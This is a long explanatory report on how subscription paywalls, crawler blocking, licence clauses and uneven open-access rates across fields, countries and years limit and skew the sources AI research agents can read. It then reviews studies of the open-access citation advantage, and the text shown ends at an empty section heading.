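# How paywalls and crawler blocking skew the evidence AI research agents see

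## What is an AI research agent, and what can keep it from reading a source?

A research agent is an AI system that plans searches, opens sources and writes a cited report with little human direction. Online assistants such as ChatGPT Deep Research and Gemini Deep Research run on the provider's servers, and people use them through a chat window. Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code run on the user's machine and can use a browser where the user is already logged in to a library. Other tools, such as Elicit and Undermind, serve academics and search a stored collection of papers instead of the live web.

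An AI research agent's report can draw only on the sources the agent managed to open and what its underlying model retains from training. Much scholarly writing requires a subscription, and many websites block automated visitors. The fraction of the relevant literature that an agent can read in full is its accessible share. If the unreadable papers were a random sample of that literature, a low share would leave the agent with less evidence, but it would still tend towards the same answer. The central question is therefore whether the readable papers differ from the literature as a whole in ways that change the conclusions.

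### From a question to a citation

A research agent searches repeatedly, whereas earlier systems searched once and then answered. *SAGE* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well such agents find papers, describes this process formally. At each step *i*, the agent thinks, uses a tool, or answers. When it uses the search tool, it sends a sub-query *q<sub>i</sub>* and receives a set of documents, *D<sub>i</sub>* = Retrieve(*q<sub>i</sub>*). The final answer depends on the union of these sets. An access barrier removes documents from one or more of the *D<sub>i</sub>*, and the agent misses them unless a later query returns another copy.

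Failing to open one paper can cause an agent to miss others, because what it reads in each round shapes what it searches for in the next. *Deep Research in the Era of Agentic AI* (Jaradeh and Auer, 2025) describes this cycle as plan, act, reflect. When the agent cannot open a paper, it also cannot see the paper's reference list or vocabulary, either of which might have led to further papers.

In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues asked several agents to find every peer-reviewed article containing the phrase "Spanish plume", the name of a weather pattern that brings severe storms to western Europe.

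The agent first turns the request into search queries. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model splits the question into concepts, adds date limits and writes search strings in the syntax of each of seven databases. The agent can miss a source at this stage if it has no connection to the database that lists it, or if the query uses a word that the paper does not. The Spanish-plume request named four places to look, including Web of Science, which requires a subscription. Neither coding agent could use it without a university login.

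Each query then goes to a search index, the stored record that a search engine uses instead of the live web. Web of Science's index covers titles, abstracts and keywords, while Google Scholar's covers full text. A search for "Spanish plume" can therefore find an article that mentions the term only once, in its ninth paragraph, in Google Scholar but not in Web of Science.

The index returns a list of results, typically with a title, a link and a few lines of text (the snippet) for each, and the agent chooses which to open. Weidener and colleagues' system starts with several hundred candidate papers. One model compares each abstract with the question, then a second model grades the remaining papers, leaving 15 to 25. This filtering happens before any publisher has refused access, but it already puts a paper at a disadvantage if its relevant finding appears only in the body, because the first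 step uses abstracts.

After searching, the agent tries to open the page. According to Anthropic's developer manual, *Web fetch tool*, Claude can fetch only addresses that the user supplied or that an earlier search or fetch returned, so gaps in the search results carry over to this step. Google's equivalent tool first looks for the page in an internal cache and goes to the live site only if it finds no copy there, according to *URL context*. A fetch can fail because the server returns an error, the agent has sent too many requests, or the page assembles its text with JavaScript, code that runs in the visitor's browser and that Anthropic's tool does not support. Google's tool does not support paywalled pages or pages that require a sign-in.

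Both tools report whether a fetch succeeded, but this doesn't always show whether the agent got the source, or why it didn't. Anthropic has a single code for pages that return an error, so a deliberate refusal and a dead link can look the same in the log. A paywall often produces no error. The publisher's page loads normally, with the abstract and an offer to sell the rest, so an agent that checks only for errors can record the paper as opened.

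Even a successful fetch may return only part of a paper. Developers can cap how many tokens (the word fragments that language models process) the tool passes on. In Anthropic's manual, one sample cap is 100,000 tokens and a typical research PDF is about 125,000, so the tool would cut off the last fifth of such a paper. That fifth may be only references, but it sometimes includes the limitations section or an appendix with the main robustness checks.

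Finally, the agent writes its report. Weidener and colleagues' system divides the texts it has downloaded into passages, picks those closest to the question and composes an answer with citations. Readers see the claims and their references, but they can't see which papers were lost at earlier steps unless the agent lists them.

### The barriers

A subscription paywall restricts the full text to people who have paid or whose library has. Publishers recognise these readers by their login or network, so what an agent can read depends on who runs it. Al Kalbani and colleagues point out that the same agent with the same question has more to read inside a university session than on the open web. Some developers never try to get past paywalls. Weidener and colleagues, for example, built their system to rely on open-access text, citing the prohibitive cost of automated access to licensed content.

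Websites can also restrict automated visitors specifically. A site can list which pages they may fetch in a public file called robots.txt, but compliance is voluntary. With active blocking, the server itself refuses the request, for instance with an error page or a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from programs. Google Scholar stopped both coding agents in the Spanish-plume search this way. Anthropic states that its robots will not try to bypass CAPTCHAs on the sites they crawl.

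A website can block one company's agent but not another's. The American Meteorological Society's website, for example, blocked automated requests from Claude Code but allowed them from Codex. Two agents' reports may therefore differ only because of the website's settings, not because of the models.

Publishers store some text in a form that software cannot search. For articles in the journal *Weather* from before about 2005, the publisher, Wiley, provides the catalogue entry and reference list as text but the body only as a scanned image. A person can read the scan, but a phrase search cannot match anything in it until someone runs character-recognition software on the page, so even a full-text index may hold little more than the title.

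The remaining barrier is legal, and the agent may never run into it. Many of the licences that libraries sign with publishers now restrict what readers may do with AI tools. In Wolters Kluwer's *Unfair licensing practices*, library representatives describe a noticeable push by publishers since 2023 to stop library users from combining e-books and e-journals with AI systems. The clauses vary a good deal, even for one publisher. According to the University of Zurich's *AI and Licensed Full Texts*, readers there may use Wiley's journals with a third-party AI system if the provider is properly licensed, keeps the content confidential and does not train on it. Wiley's licence for German institutions, set out in the Max Planck Digital Library's *Nutzungsbedingungen Wiley DEAL*, forbids readers to use the licensed products, or any substantial part of them, as input for AI tools without Wiley's express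 written permission.

Other clauses are hard to interpret. Karafit, on a help page of the Kenyon College library in Ohio, quotes the terms of EBSCO, a large supplier of research databases. The terms bar users from combining its databases with an AI tool, but allow them to view or store the content in software that may have AI tools running inside it. It is unclear whether a browser with a built-in assistant falls under the ban or the exception. In all these cases the text loads, but the reader or the library may be in breach of contract. Whether an agent reads text that it could technically fetch therefore depends on how careful its developer is.

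### Free to read, closed to machines

Open access means free to read online, and an article can become open in several ways:

- Gold: the publisher makes the article free at once, under an open licence, in a journal where every article is free.
- Hybrid: the publisher does the same for a single article, usually for a fee, in a journal that otherwise charges subscribers.
- Green: the author deposits a copy, often the accepted manuscript, in a public repository.
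- Bronze: the publisher lets anyone read the article on its own site but grants no open licence, and can withdraw it later.
- Diamond: the journal is free for readers and charges authors nothing, because a university, society or funder pays.

All five describe what a person may read, but sites sometimes block programs from fetching the same articles. For example, the American Meteorological Society's journals are free to read one year after publication, but the site still blocked Claude Code.

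PubMed Central, the free archive of biomedical papers run by the US National Institutes of Health, lets anyone open an article in a browser but restricts automated retrieval. *PMC Open Access Subset* warns that not all of these articles are available for text mining, and it prohibits systematic automated retrieval except through four named services. An agent that works through the ordinary article pages one after another appears to violate these terms, even where the same text is available through one of those services.

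Free articles also differ in their licences. A 2017 version of the same page, PubMed Central's *Open Access Subset*, noted that some journals use "open access" for articles that are free at publication but still under traditional copyright, which is roughly the bronze case. Even a formal open licence may limit use with AI. The Creative Commons licence CC BY allows any reuse with credit, and the University of Zurich library lists no restrictions on using such articles with AI. The variants marked ND, for "no derivatives", forbid altered versions, and the library takes that to cover AI output that counts as a derivative work. The University of Fribourg's *Restrictions on the use of electronic resources with artificial intelligence tools* groups Elsevier and Wiley articles licensed under CC BY-NC-ND, which also rules out commercial use, with those publishers' closed papers as restricted. A count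 of open-access articles can therefore overstate how many an agent may use.

An agent that hits a paywall on the publisher's site may still find a green open-access copy in a repository and read nearly the same text there.

### What the model absorbed and what the agent retrieves

During training, a language model learns from a large body of text. Jaradeh and Auer call the result a dated snapshot of the world. Retrieval happens later, while the agent works on its answer, and brings in specific pages as they are at that time or as a cache last stored them. A barrier can affect training or retrieval without affecting the other.

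AI companies use training crawlers to collect pages for training a model, and separate retrieval fetchers to open or index pages so that a model can answer a user's question. OpenAI uses GPTBot for training, OAI-SearchBot to build its search results and ChatGPT-User to open pages when a user's request calls for them. Anthropic's equivalents are ClaudeBot, Claude-SearchBot and Claude-User. A newspaper that blocks GPTBot but allows OAI-SearchBot is asking OpenAI not to train on its articles, while still letting ChatGPT find and cite them. If it blocks only OAI-SearchBot, its articles won't appear in ChatGPT's search answers, except as bare links, but they may still be used to train the next model.

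*Restricting Innovation* (Samberg and Hansen, 2024) describes lucrative contracts that allowed large technology companies to train AI on content from publishers such as Wiley and Taylor & Francis. A model may therefore have learned from a closed-access paper that an agent running on the same model cannot open, and that a reader at a German university is not allowed to paste into it.

Training does not make up for a page the agent cannot read. A model does not store a copy of each article that it can look up. It may reproduce the general finding of a much-discussed paper but get the sample size wrong, or mix up two papers by the same group, and neither the agent nor its reader can check the claim against the text. Memory also makes it harder to study how access affects agents, because an agent that correctly states what a closed paper found may have read an open copy, seen a summary or remembered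 it from training.

### Citing a paper from its abstract

When an agent can't get a paper's full text, it can usually still see the title, the abstract, a snippet, and perhaps a sentence about the paper in another paper. It can cite the paper on that basis, and the citation looks the same as one based on a full reading. Some systems skip the full text by design. Weidener and colleagues' tool has a fast mode that finishes within seconds and uses only titles, abstracts and citation data, even for papers that are free.

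Human researchers also cite from abstracts, often without harm. The librarian Tay, in *What Academic "Deep Research" Is Really For*, calls a claim source-faithful if it appears somewhere in the cited document. A claim taken from an abstract will normally pass that test, since the abstract is part of the document, but it can still mislead. Abstracts are short and give the main result, while failed secondary outcomes, odd choices of control group and the authors' own doubts tend to be in the body. An agent that has only the abstract cannot weigh these, and a reader who checks the citation against the same abstract will find nothing wrong.

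*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a report on groups of agents doing research together, uses a stricter standard, counting a search only when the agent has retrieved the source and read it. Under that rule, a closed-access paper known only from its abstract counts as unread, even if it appears in the reference list.

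## How much research is open, and how does that vary by field, country and age?

How often an agent has to settle for an abstract depends first on how much of the literature is free to read. *The machine use of human beings* (Hook, 2026) classed 30% of 124 million journal articles from 1945 to 2025 as open. That figure excludes bronze articles, which are free to read but unlicensed. Including them raises the share to 40%, so most of these articles are closed on either definition.

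The eighty-year average doesn't show how steeply the open share has risen. Only 11% of articles from 2000 are open, but the yearly share passed half in 2020, at 52%, and reached 61% in 2025. Most of the open articles from 2025 are gold. Green articles fell from 7% of the total in 2010 to less than 2% now. This doesn't mean that authors have stopped posting their papers, because Hook counts an article as green only when the publisher offers no free copy, and authors who post preprints now often publish openly as well.

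The yearly number of closed science and engineering papers more than doubled between 2003 and 2022, even though their share of the total fell from 58% to 45%. These figures come from *Open-Access Publishing in a Global Context* (2025), a brief from NCSES, the US National Science Foundation's statistics centre. It covers papers in Scopus, a large index owned by Elsevier.

### Why the counts disagree

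The *OA Dashboard* from STM, the trade association of academic publishers, puts the open share for 2025 at 50%: 44% gold (which for STM includes hybrid articles), 3% green and 3% bronze. Excluding bronze, as Hook does, lowers the share to 47%, which is 14 points below Hook's figure.

Most of that gap probably comes from the use of different indexes. Hook used Dimensions, which includes almost any article with a DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers register for a paper. STM's *Methodology & Notes* lists Scopus as its source, and Scopus selects its journals. Many of the small journals that Scopus leaves out are free to read. STM also counts conference papers, which may be less open than articles. At Cnam, a Paris institution for engineering and adult education, 41% of proceedings papers are open, compared with 71% of articles, according to Cnam's *Baromètre de la science ouverte* (2026).

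Whether a report counts papers of unknown status makes a smaller difference to the open share. In NCSES's data for 2022, 48% of papers are open, 45% are closed and the rest are of unknown status. The National Science Board's *Publications Output* leaves out the unknowns and reports 51% for the same year. Leaving them out raises the open share for 2003 from 17% to 23%.

The open share also depends on when it is counted, because many repository copies become free only after an embargo, a waiting period set by the publisher or the author. Of French doctoral theses defended in 2023, 76% are free to read, compared with 70% of those defended in 2024. The French Ministry of Higher Education's *Le Baromètre français de la Science Ouverte 2025* (2026) attributes the lower figure to embargoes still in force.

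Most of these counts rely on one database, Unpaywall, which records where free copies of articles exist. When Unpaywall changed its methods, the open rate for French publications fell for every year back to 2013. The ministry's reported rate dropped from 67% in its previous edition to 62%, but it interprets the result as a plateau that began in 2022. A gap of a few points between two counts therefore means little. Gaps of 20 points or more between fields, measured by one method on the same day, are more reliable.

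### Fields

The most useful comparison between fields is the French Ministry of Higher Education's *Baromètre français de la Science Ouverte* (2025), which gives the share of French researchers' 2023 papers that were free to read in December 2024. Mathematics had the highest share at 80%, followed by basic biology, chemistry, and physics with astronomy at 77% each. Computer science was at 65%, medical research and the humanities were at 60%, and the social sciences were lowest at 52%. In biomedicine, this means an agent asked how a protein works will find more of the literature open than one asked whether a treatment helps patients.

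The ministry does not report law separately for articles, but it does for doctoral theses. Fewer than half of theses in law and literature are free to read, compared with more than 90% in mathematics.

French papers are only a small part of the world's output, but a sample from another field, astrophysics, fits the pattern. *Open Science in Astrophysics* (2026) found that 80.5% of papers were open, with little variation between subfields (78% to 82%). Open papers are a much smaller share of broader groupings. *Discoverability matters* (2026), a study of which papers patents cite, found that 66% to 75% of articles are closed in every broad domain of the OpenAlex index, with more closed publishing in the physical sciences than in the life sciences. OpenAlex's physical sciences include engineering and materials science, so a domain average can hide a mostly open field like astrophysics.

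Preprint habits explain much of the difference between fields. A year earlier, News Tank's *Baromètre science ouverte 2023* (2024) reproduced the French figures by route. In mathematics, 79% of papers were open but only 37% were free on publishers' sites, which leaves 42% that were free only in an archive. The same subtraction gives 32% for computer science, 8% for medical research and 7% for the humanities. An agent that checks only the publisher's page would miss more than half of the free mathematics papers, but only about one in eight of the free humanities papers. These gaps are probably wider in France than elsewhere because it has a strong national archive, HAL.

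Hook found that 88–93% of archived (green) copies are the version the author first submitted, so an agent reading one may miss corrections made during peer review.

Author fees used to hold back open access in the social sciences and humanities, where grants are smaller and journals were slow to offer an open option. STM's *Open Access Uptake by Discipline* shows that publishers offered gold for 39% of papers in these fields in 2015 and for 84% in 2025. The gold share is now one point higher there than in science, technology and medicine. That comparison leaves out archives, which the low French figure for social science includes. On publishers' sites alone, French social science (39%) was slightly ahead of French mathematics (37%) in 2023. Social scientists are behind overall mainly because they deposit fewer copies in archives.

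All these rates make fields that publish in books look more open than they are. Hook counted only journal articles. The French national figures cover only works with a DOI, and the University of Montpellier's *Open Science Barometer* warns that the humanities and social sciences may be under-represented under the same restriction. At Cnam, 36% of book chapters are open, about half the rate for articles. So the 60% figure for French humanities probably overstates how much of a historian's or legal scholar's reading an agent could open.

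### Countries, fees and the choice of index

Northern Europe leads in gold open access, according to publishers' own figures. STM's *Open Access Uptake by Countries/Regions* assigns each paper to its corresponding author's country. For 2024, it lists 80% of papers from Sweden as gold, 74% from the Netherlands, 68% from Britain, 29% from China and 22% from India. China and India produced about a third of the world's papers that year, and their output is growing by more than 10% a year, which slows the rise in the world average.

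Authors in low-income countries published 62% of their 2022 papers in gold journals, compared with 30% in high-income countries and 26% in lower-middle-income ones, according to NCSES, which counts only fully open journals as gold. Fee waivers are a likely reason, because publishers often waive the whole fee for authors in the poorest countries but only part of it for those in middle-income countries. A researcher in India may therefore have to pay when one in Malawi does not. The low-income countries' gold papers number only 8,132, under 1% of the world's gold output, so they mostly help an agent with questions about those countries.

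Latin America took another route, with universities and public bodies paying for journals. *Impact of Open Access Policy on Brazilian Science and Global Trends* recounts that the São Paulo Research Foundation started SciELO, a Brazilian platform for such journals, in 1997. Large indexes tend to miss journals of this type. *The open access coverage of OpenAlex, Scopus and Web of Science* (2024) found that Scopus and the older, equally selective Web of Science cover diamond and gold journals less well than OpenAlex does, and that gold journals are much more often English-only than diamond ones.

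This gap in coverage can reverse a ranking. The Curtin Open Knowledge Initiative (COKI), a university project in Australia, counts papers from 2000 to 2025. Its *Brazil* page lists 76% of papers as open, and its *Netherlands* page lists 62%. In STM's figures for 2024, the Netherlands is at 74% and Brazil is below half. Indonesia is at 58% in STM's list and 93% in COKI's *Open Access Dashboard*.

COKI and STM use different indexes. COKI also includes green copies and articles without a licence, but these additions don't explain why Brazil overtakes the Netherlands. Unlicensed articles make up roughly an eighth of the total in both countries, and papers that are free only in a repository make up 6% in Brazil and 16% in the Netherlands. Age explains part of the low Dutch figure, since COKI includes twenty-six years of papers and STM only one. It explains less about Brazil, where the likelier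 cause is that Scopus omits many small, free-to-read national journals.

COKI's coverage has also changed. Its edition ending in 2024, which Boston College's *Open Access Publishing Around the World* quotes, had 1.5 million open Indonesian papers. The edition ending in 2025 has 2.6 million, a larger increase than one more year of publishing could plausibly add.

Basson, Simard and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of data sources on the measurement of open access*, compared the open share of papers from 2015 to 2019 in Dimensions and Web of Science, using Unpaywall's categories for both. The share was about the same in both databases for Europe and North America, but in Dimensions it was 57.9% higher for South Asia, 36.6% higher for Latin America and the Caribbean, and 12.4% higher for sub-Saharan Africa. Some of the difference may come from document types, because Dimensions counts meeting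 abstracts and editorials as articles. Small national journals are still the most plausible main cause, because the gap is concentrated in the regions whose journals Web of Science mostly leaves out.

Céspedes, Hare and colleagues (2026), in *Funders' open access mandates*, report a finding that doesn't fit this explanation. Very few papers backed by Brazilian and Mexican funders were open, and results from the broader Dimensions index were similar. But grant-funded papers are not typical of a country's output, because researchers with grants often choose the journals of large commercial publishers for their prestige. In journals owned by the seven biggest publishers, 41–47% of the Brazilian-funded papers are open, compared with 70–71% in other journals. An agent looking for Brazilian research may therefore be able to open papers in local journals more easily than those in internationally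 prominent ones, if its search index lists the local journals.

That is a big condition. Maddi, Maisonobe and Boukacem-Zeghmouri (2024), in *Geographical and Disciplinary Coverage of Open Access Journals*, started from ROAD, an international directory of 62,701 free scholarly resources. Web of Science lists 6,157 of them, Scopus 7,351 and OpenAlex 34,217. Full coverage is not a realistic target, since ROAD includes some repositories and research blogs, but the differences between the indexes are large. To compare regions, Maddi and colleagues divide a region's share of an index's open journals by its share of ROAD:

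coverage index = (region's share of the open journals in the index) ÷ (region's share of ROAD)

A value of 1 means proportional coverage. Oceania scores 4.30 in Web of Science, 3.39 in Scopus and 1.46 in OpenAlex. South American journals are over-represented in Scopus and OpenAlex but under-represented in Web of Science. Africa's score is no higher in OpenAlex than in Web of Science.

Work in languages other than English is even harder to find. *Beyond openness* (2025) compared OpenAlex with Wanfang, a Chinese database. OpenAlex had 70% of Wanfang's journals in biology and 64% of those in medicine, but only 15% in politics and law (10 of 66). The French Ministry of Higher Education (2025) says that Web of Science captures less than 60% of France's scientific publications, while the ministry's own monitor captures more than 90%.

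The open share of an index is calculated only from the papers it lists, so it can be high even when the index omits most of a country's law journals and an agent searching it won't find them. Errors in the catalogue can also hide papers that are listed. Maddi and colleagues cite a manual check of 6,836 articles which found that OpenAlex labels too many papers as English, so an agent that filters by language will miss some papers in other languages.

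### Older work

Hook's yearly figures allow a rough estimate of the accessible share, *p*, for a topic whose literature is spread over several years. If *w<sub>y</sub>* is the fraction of the relevant papers from year *y*, and *o<sub>y</sub>* is the fraction of that year's papers that are open, then

*p* ≈ Σ *w<sub>y</sub>* × *o<sub>y</sub>*

For a topic with half its papers from 2000 and half from 2020, this gives 0.5 × 0.11 + 0.5 × 0.52, or about 32%. If all the papers are from 2025, it gives 61%. The estimate assumes that the topic is as open as average and that the agent can find and fetch every open copy. Blocked websites would lower it, and readable bronze articles would raise it.

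How much this matters depends on the question. Hook found that about 45% of the references in journal articles are to work from the previous five years and only about 10% to work more than twenty years old. An agent summarising a fast-moving field loses little if it can't read older articles, but one tracing the origin of a method, or looking for early reports of harm from a long-used drug, needs articles from a period when about one in ten is open.

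Old papers that are free can also be hard for a program to use. Some, like the pre-2005 articles in *Weather*, exist only as scanned images. Of the few open articles from 2000, 47% have no licence on record, compared with 11% of those from 2025. A developer who wants clear permission would have to skip articles without one.

### What the new mandates change

Research funders have pushed for openness since the mid-2000s, and their rules have recently become stricter. Under Plan S, which took effect in 2021, a group of mostly European funders requires immediate open access to the work they pay for. The US National Institutes of Health used to let authors wait up to 12 months before their papers became free in PubMed Central. Since 1 July 2025, authors must submit the accepted manuscript by the date of publication, with no embargo. The change should mostly help agents read the newest biomedical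 papers.

Céspedes and colleagues compared papers backed by 36 major funders, most of them Plan S members, with papers that had other funding or none. Outside the arts and humanities, papers backed by the 36 funders were open more often than papers backed by other funders. Openness also rose after 2020 among papers that reported no funding, so funders' mandates can't be the only cause. "Read-and-publish" agreements, in which a university pays a publisher one sum to cover its subscriptions and its authors' fees, also contributed to the growth. Researchers at universities without such an agreement still have to find money for the fees or use a free route.

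Many authors neither pay for gold open access nor upload a copy to a repository. In 2025 publishers offered a gold option for 84% of papers, and authors took it for 44%. Céspedes and colleagues cite earlier work showing that publishers' rules would let authors deposit more than 80% of research in a repository. Much of today's closed research could therefore have been open if someone had paid the fee or uploaded a copy.

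Funder mandates also don't cover many papers. More than a third of the 28.8 million papers in that study report no funding. The new NIH rule does not apply to closed papers from earlier decades, or to authors in China, who write 28% of the world's papers and work in a system that enforces open publishing unevenly. Even when a paper is deposited in PubMed Central, a program may not be allowed to fetch it, because the archive limits automated retrieval.

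The figures below are comparable only where the source, the years and the definition match.

| Field or region | Share open | Years of publication | Source and index | What counts as open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World, journal articles | 30% | 1945–2025 | Hook, Dimensions | Gold, hybrid, green; no bronze |
| World, journal articles | 40% | 1945–2025 | Hook, Dimensions | As above, plus bronze |
| World, journal articles | 61% | 2025 | Hook, Dimensions | Gold, hybrid, green; no bronze |
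| World, including conference papers | 50% | 2025 | STM, Scopus | Gold, hybrid, green, bronze |
| Mathematics, France | 80% | 2023 | French Ministry of Higher Education | Free copy at publisher or in archive; no licence condition stated |
| Physics and astronomy, France | 77% | 2023 | French Ministry of Higher Education | Same |
| Basic biology, France | 77% | 2023 | French Ministry of Higher Education | Same |
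| Computer science, France | 65% | 2023 | French Ministry of Higher Education | Same |
| Medical research, France | 60% | 2023 | French Ministry of Higher Education | Same |
| Humanities, France | 60% | 2023 | French Ministry of Higher Education | Same |
| Social sciences, France | 52% | 2023 | French Ministry of Higher Education | Same |
| Law, France (doctoral theses only) | under 50% | 2022 | French Ministry of Higher Education | Thesis free online |
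| Low-income countries | 62% | 2022 | NCSES, Scopus | Fully open journals only |
| High-income countries | 30% | 2022 | NCSES, Scopus | Fully open journals only |
| Lower-middle-income countries | 26% | 2022 | NCSES, Scopus | Fully open journals only |
| Europe | 61% | 2024 | STM, Scopus | Gold and hybrid; no green or bronze |
| China | 29% | 2024 | STM, Scopus | Gold and hybrid; no green or bronze |
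| India | 22% | 2024 | STM, Scopus | Gold and hybrid; no green or bronze |
| Netherlands | 74% | 2024 | STM, Scopus | Gold and hybrid; no green or bronze |
| Netherlands | 62% | 2000–2025 | COKI | Any free copy, with or without a licence |
| Brazil | 76% | 2000–2025 | COKI | Any free copy, with or without a licence |
| Indonesia | 93% | 2000–2025 | COKI | Any free copy, with or without a licence |
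| United States | 44% | 2000–2024 | COKI, quoted by Boston College | Any free copy, with or without a licence |

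## Are open papers cited more by human researchers, and is openness the cause?

A field's open share sets a limit on how many papers an agent can read, but it doesn't show whether those papers resemble the closed ones. Human researchers have faced the same paywalls for decades, and since 2001 many studies have compared how often they cite open and closed papers. Open papers often receive more citations than similar closed ones, a difference known as the open-access citation advantage. Maddi and Sapinho (2022), in *Does Open Access Really Increase Impact?*, express it as a percentage:

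advantage = (*C*<sub>open</sub> − *C*<sub>closed</sub>) ÷ *C*<sub>closed</sub> × 100

Here *C* is a group's average citation score, normalised so that papers from different fields and years are comparable.

The cause of the advantage matters for agents. If openness itself brings citations, human researchers already lean towards what they can open. If authors open their best work, the open papers were different to begin with, and an agent that reads only those papers has an unrepresentative sample. There are four main explanations:

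- Easier access: researchers without a subscription can read the open paper, so more people are in a position to cite it.
- Selection: authors pay the fee, or post a copy, for the papers they think are strongest.
- Earlier posting: a preprint appears months before the journal version and has longer to collect citations.
- Better-placed authors: large, well-funded or well-known groups publish openly more often, and their papers would attract citations anyway.

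Causation can also run in the other direction. Eysenbach (2006), in *Citation Advantage of Open Access Articles*, points out that authors and readers may post a paper online because it is already in demand.

### What 134 studies add up to

Langham-Putrow, Bakker and Riegelman (2021), in *Is the open access citation advantage real?*, searched 17 databases and found 134 studies that compared citations to open and closed articles. Of these, 64 (47.8%) found an advantage for open articles, 37 (27.6%) found none, and 32 found one only in part of their sample, such as certain journals or years. One was inconclusive.

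The reviewers rated 131 of the 134 studies, nearly 98%, as having a high risk of bias. Of the other three, one found a citation advantage, one found none and one found it only in a subset. Only 40 of the 134 studies acknowledged that something other than openness might explain their result, and not all of those adjusted for it. The ratings may be a little harsh, because the reviewers used a checklist designed for library research in general, so a study could lose marks for not justifying its time frame even if its comparison was sound.

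More studies found a citation advantage (47.8%) than found none (27.6%), but a count of findings gives no effect size. If openness raises citations by 8%, a study of 300 articles would probably miss the difference and be counted as "no advantage". A study of a million articles would be counted as "advantage", and so would a badly designed study that reported a gain of 200%. If most studies ignore selection, they will also tend to be wrong in the same direction, and adding more of them will not correct the error. The same experiment can also be counted twice. Two of the 134 studies have "randomised controlled trial" in their titles, and both concern the journals of the American Physiological Society.

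Reviewers normally estimate an effect size by averaging the studies' estimates, giving more weight to the precise ones. Langham-Putrow and colleagues decided against this after finding that *I*², which estimates how much of the variation between results goes beyond chance, was 90%. This suggests that the studies were measuring different things. *How open science helps researchers succeed* quotes an earlier review that found estimates from −5% to 600%, a range so wide that an average would mean little. A few studies with stronger designs are more informative than the count.

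### One journal, two kinds of article

Eysenbach compared articles within a single journal, which removes differences in prestige and editorial policy. *PNAS*, a leading American science journal, had begun to let authors pay $1,000 to make an article free to read immediately. Of 1,492 articles from the second half of 2004, 212 were open under this option. By October 2005, the open articles averaged 6.4 citations, compared with 4.5 for the others.

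Eysenbach found that open articles had 2.1 times the odds of other articles of being cited at least once after 4–10 months, and 2.9 times the odds after 10–16 months. These figures are adjusted for field, country, funding, number of authors and the authors' previous citation records. Odds ratios can make a difference look larger than it is. After 10–16 months, about 95% of the open articles and 86% of the others had been cited at least once.

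Philip Davis, then at Cornell University, objected that authors might have paid to open their most newsworthy papers. In *Citation advantage of Open Access articles likely explained by quality differential* (2007), he showed that 3.3% of the open articles had featured on the journal's cover, compared with 1.4% of the others, and that 15% had received press coverage, compared with 8%. Only about seven open articles made the cover, too few to explain much of the citation gap directly. But editors choose covers and can read every article, so the difference in cover rates suggests that the two groups differed in ways Eysenbach's adjustments missed.

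Eysenbach had anticipated the objection by asking authors to rate their own papers, and the 237 replies showed no significant difference between the groups in urgency, importance or quality. But most authors rated their work highly, so the survey could easily have missed a difference. Davis also noted that *PNAS* makes every article free after six months and is widely available in libraries. A six-month delay in a journal that most researchers could already read seems unlikely to produce such a large gap.

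### The randomised trials

Random assignment removes selection, because authors don't choose which papers become open. Davis, Lewenstein and colleagues (2008), in *Open access publishing, article downloads, and citations*, ran such a trial with the American Physiological Society. They made 247 randomly chosen articles in 11 of its journals free on publication and left 1,372 behind the paywall, where the society's articles normally stay for a year.

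Over the first six months, the open articles had 89% more full-text downloads, 42% more PDF downloads and 23% more unique visitors. Their abstracts had 24% fewer downloads, presumably because readers without a subscription went to the full text instead. These figures exclude known robots.

The open articles in the trial were not cited more than the closed ones. After 9–12 months, 59% of the open articles had been cited at least once, compared with 63% of the closed ones. The adjusted ratio of citation counts, open to closed, was 0.95 (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 1.10). This is evidence against the large citation advantages reported in earlier studies, but a gain of up to about 10% remains possible.

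Critics replied quickly. In the BMJ's reader responses, *Open access to research* (2008), Eysenbach argued that a year was too short to detect an effect. Cover appearances and press releases, which would normally be expected to raise citations, had not done so in the trial either. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because only 11 of the 1,619 articles had been on a cover and only five had a press release. Other expected differences did appear within the year. For example, review articles received 34% more citations than other articles. A year was therefore long enough to detect some differences, though perhaps not a slow or small effect of access.

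*Davis et al's 1-year Study of Self-Selection Bias*, a critique on the University of Southampton's website, objected that Davis had published after one year of a planned four-year study. The trial's team replied in *Still robust after three years* (2010) that the result had held.

In a larger trial, reported in *Open access, readership, citations*, Davis (2011) randomly opened 712 articles in 36 journals across the sciences, social sciences and humanities, and compared them with 2,533 controls. The open articles again had significantly more downloads and a broader audience, but over three years they were cited no more often and no sooner than the controls. Davis was more cautious in Physics World's *study queries open access benefits*, saying that any effect on citations is much smaller than earlier studies had reported.

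Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist who campaigns for open access, still objected in a reply also headed *Open access, readership, citations* (Harnad, 2011). He argued that the trial needed a third group, made up of articles that authors had chosen to post themselves. If that group had shown an advantage and the randomly opened one had not, selection would be the likely cause. Without that group, Davis might simply have failed to reproduce the usual finding. This is a fair objection to the claim that selection explains the earlier results, but it doesn't affect the narrower finding that opening these articles at random brought no detectable gain in citations.

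Harnad's other point is more damaging. Most of the closed articles became free after a year, so for much of its three years the trial compared open articles with other open articles. It tested a head start of about a year and could not show what happens when a paper stays closed for good, as much of the older literature does.

### Mandated and voluntary archiving

Harnad had already helped to test selection in another way, by studying universities that require their researchers to deposit a free copy of every paper. If the citation advantage came from authors choosing their best work to make open, the requirement should shrink it, because weaker papers would become open too.

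*Self-Selected or Mandated, Open Access Increases Citation Impact for Higher Quality Research* (Gargouri, Hajjem and colleagues, 2010) compared 6,215 papers from four institutions with early open-access mandates, including the particle physics laboratory CERN, with 20,982 papers on similar subjects from the same journals and years. About 60% of the papers from the mandating institutions were open, against about 15% of the others. The citation advantage of open papers was no smaller for mandated copies than for voluntary ones, and the team concluded that openness was the cause. The most-cited papers gained the most.

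The main weakness of this evidence is that authors ignored the mandate for 40% of their papers, which may have been the less important ones. Gargouri and colleagues accept that this is logically possible but consider it increasingly implausible, because a fourfold rise in archiving should at least have reduced the citation advantage.

Their own results leave some room for doubt. On the study's logarithmic scale, the citation advantage of open papers from the mandating institutions was 1.54 over closed papers from the same institutions, but only 0.65 over closed papers from elsewhere. Authors tending not to deposit their weaker papers would explain the difference, but the confidence intervals are wide and overlap, so it could also be chance. The design also does not separate the effect of openness from that of earlier posting, and physicists often share papers before journals publish them.

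### When journals or publishers decide

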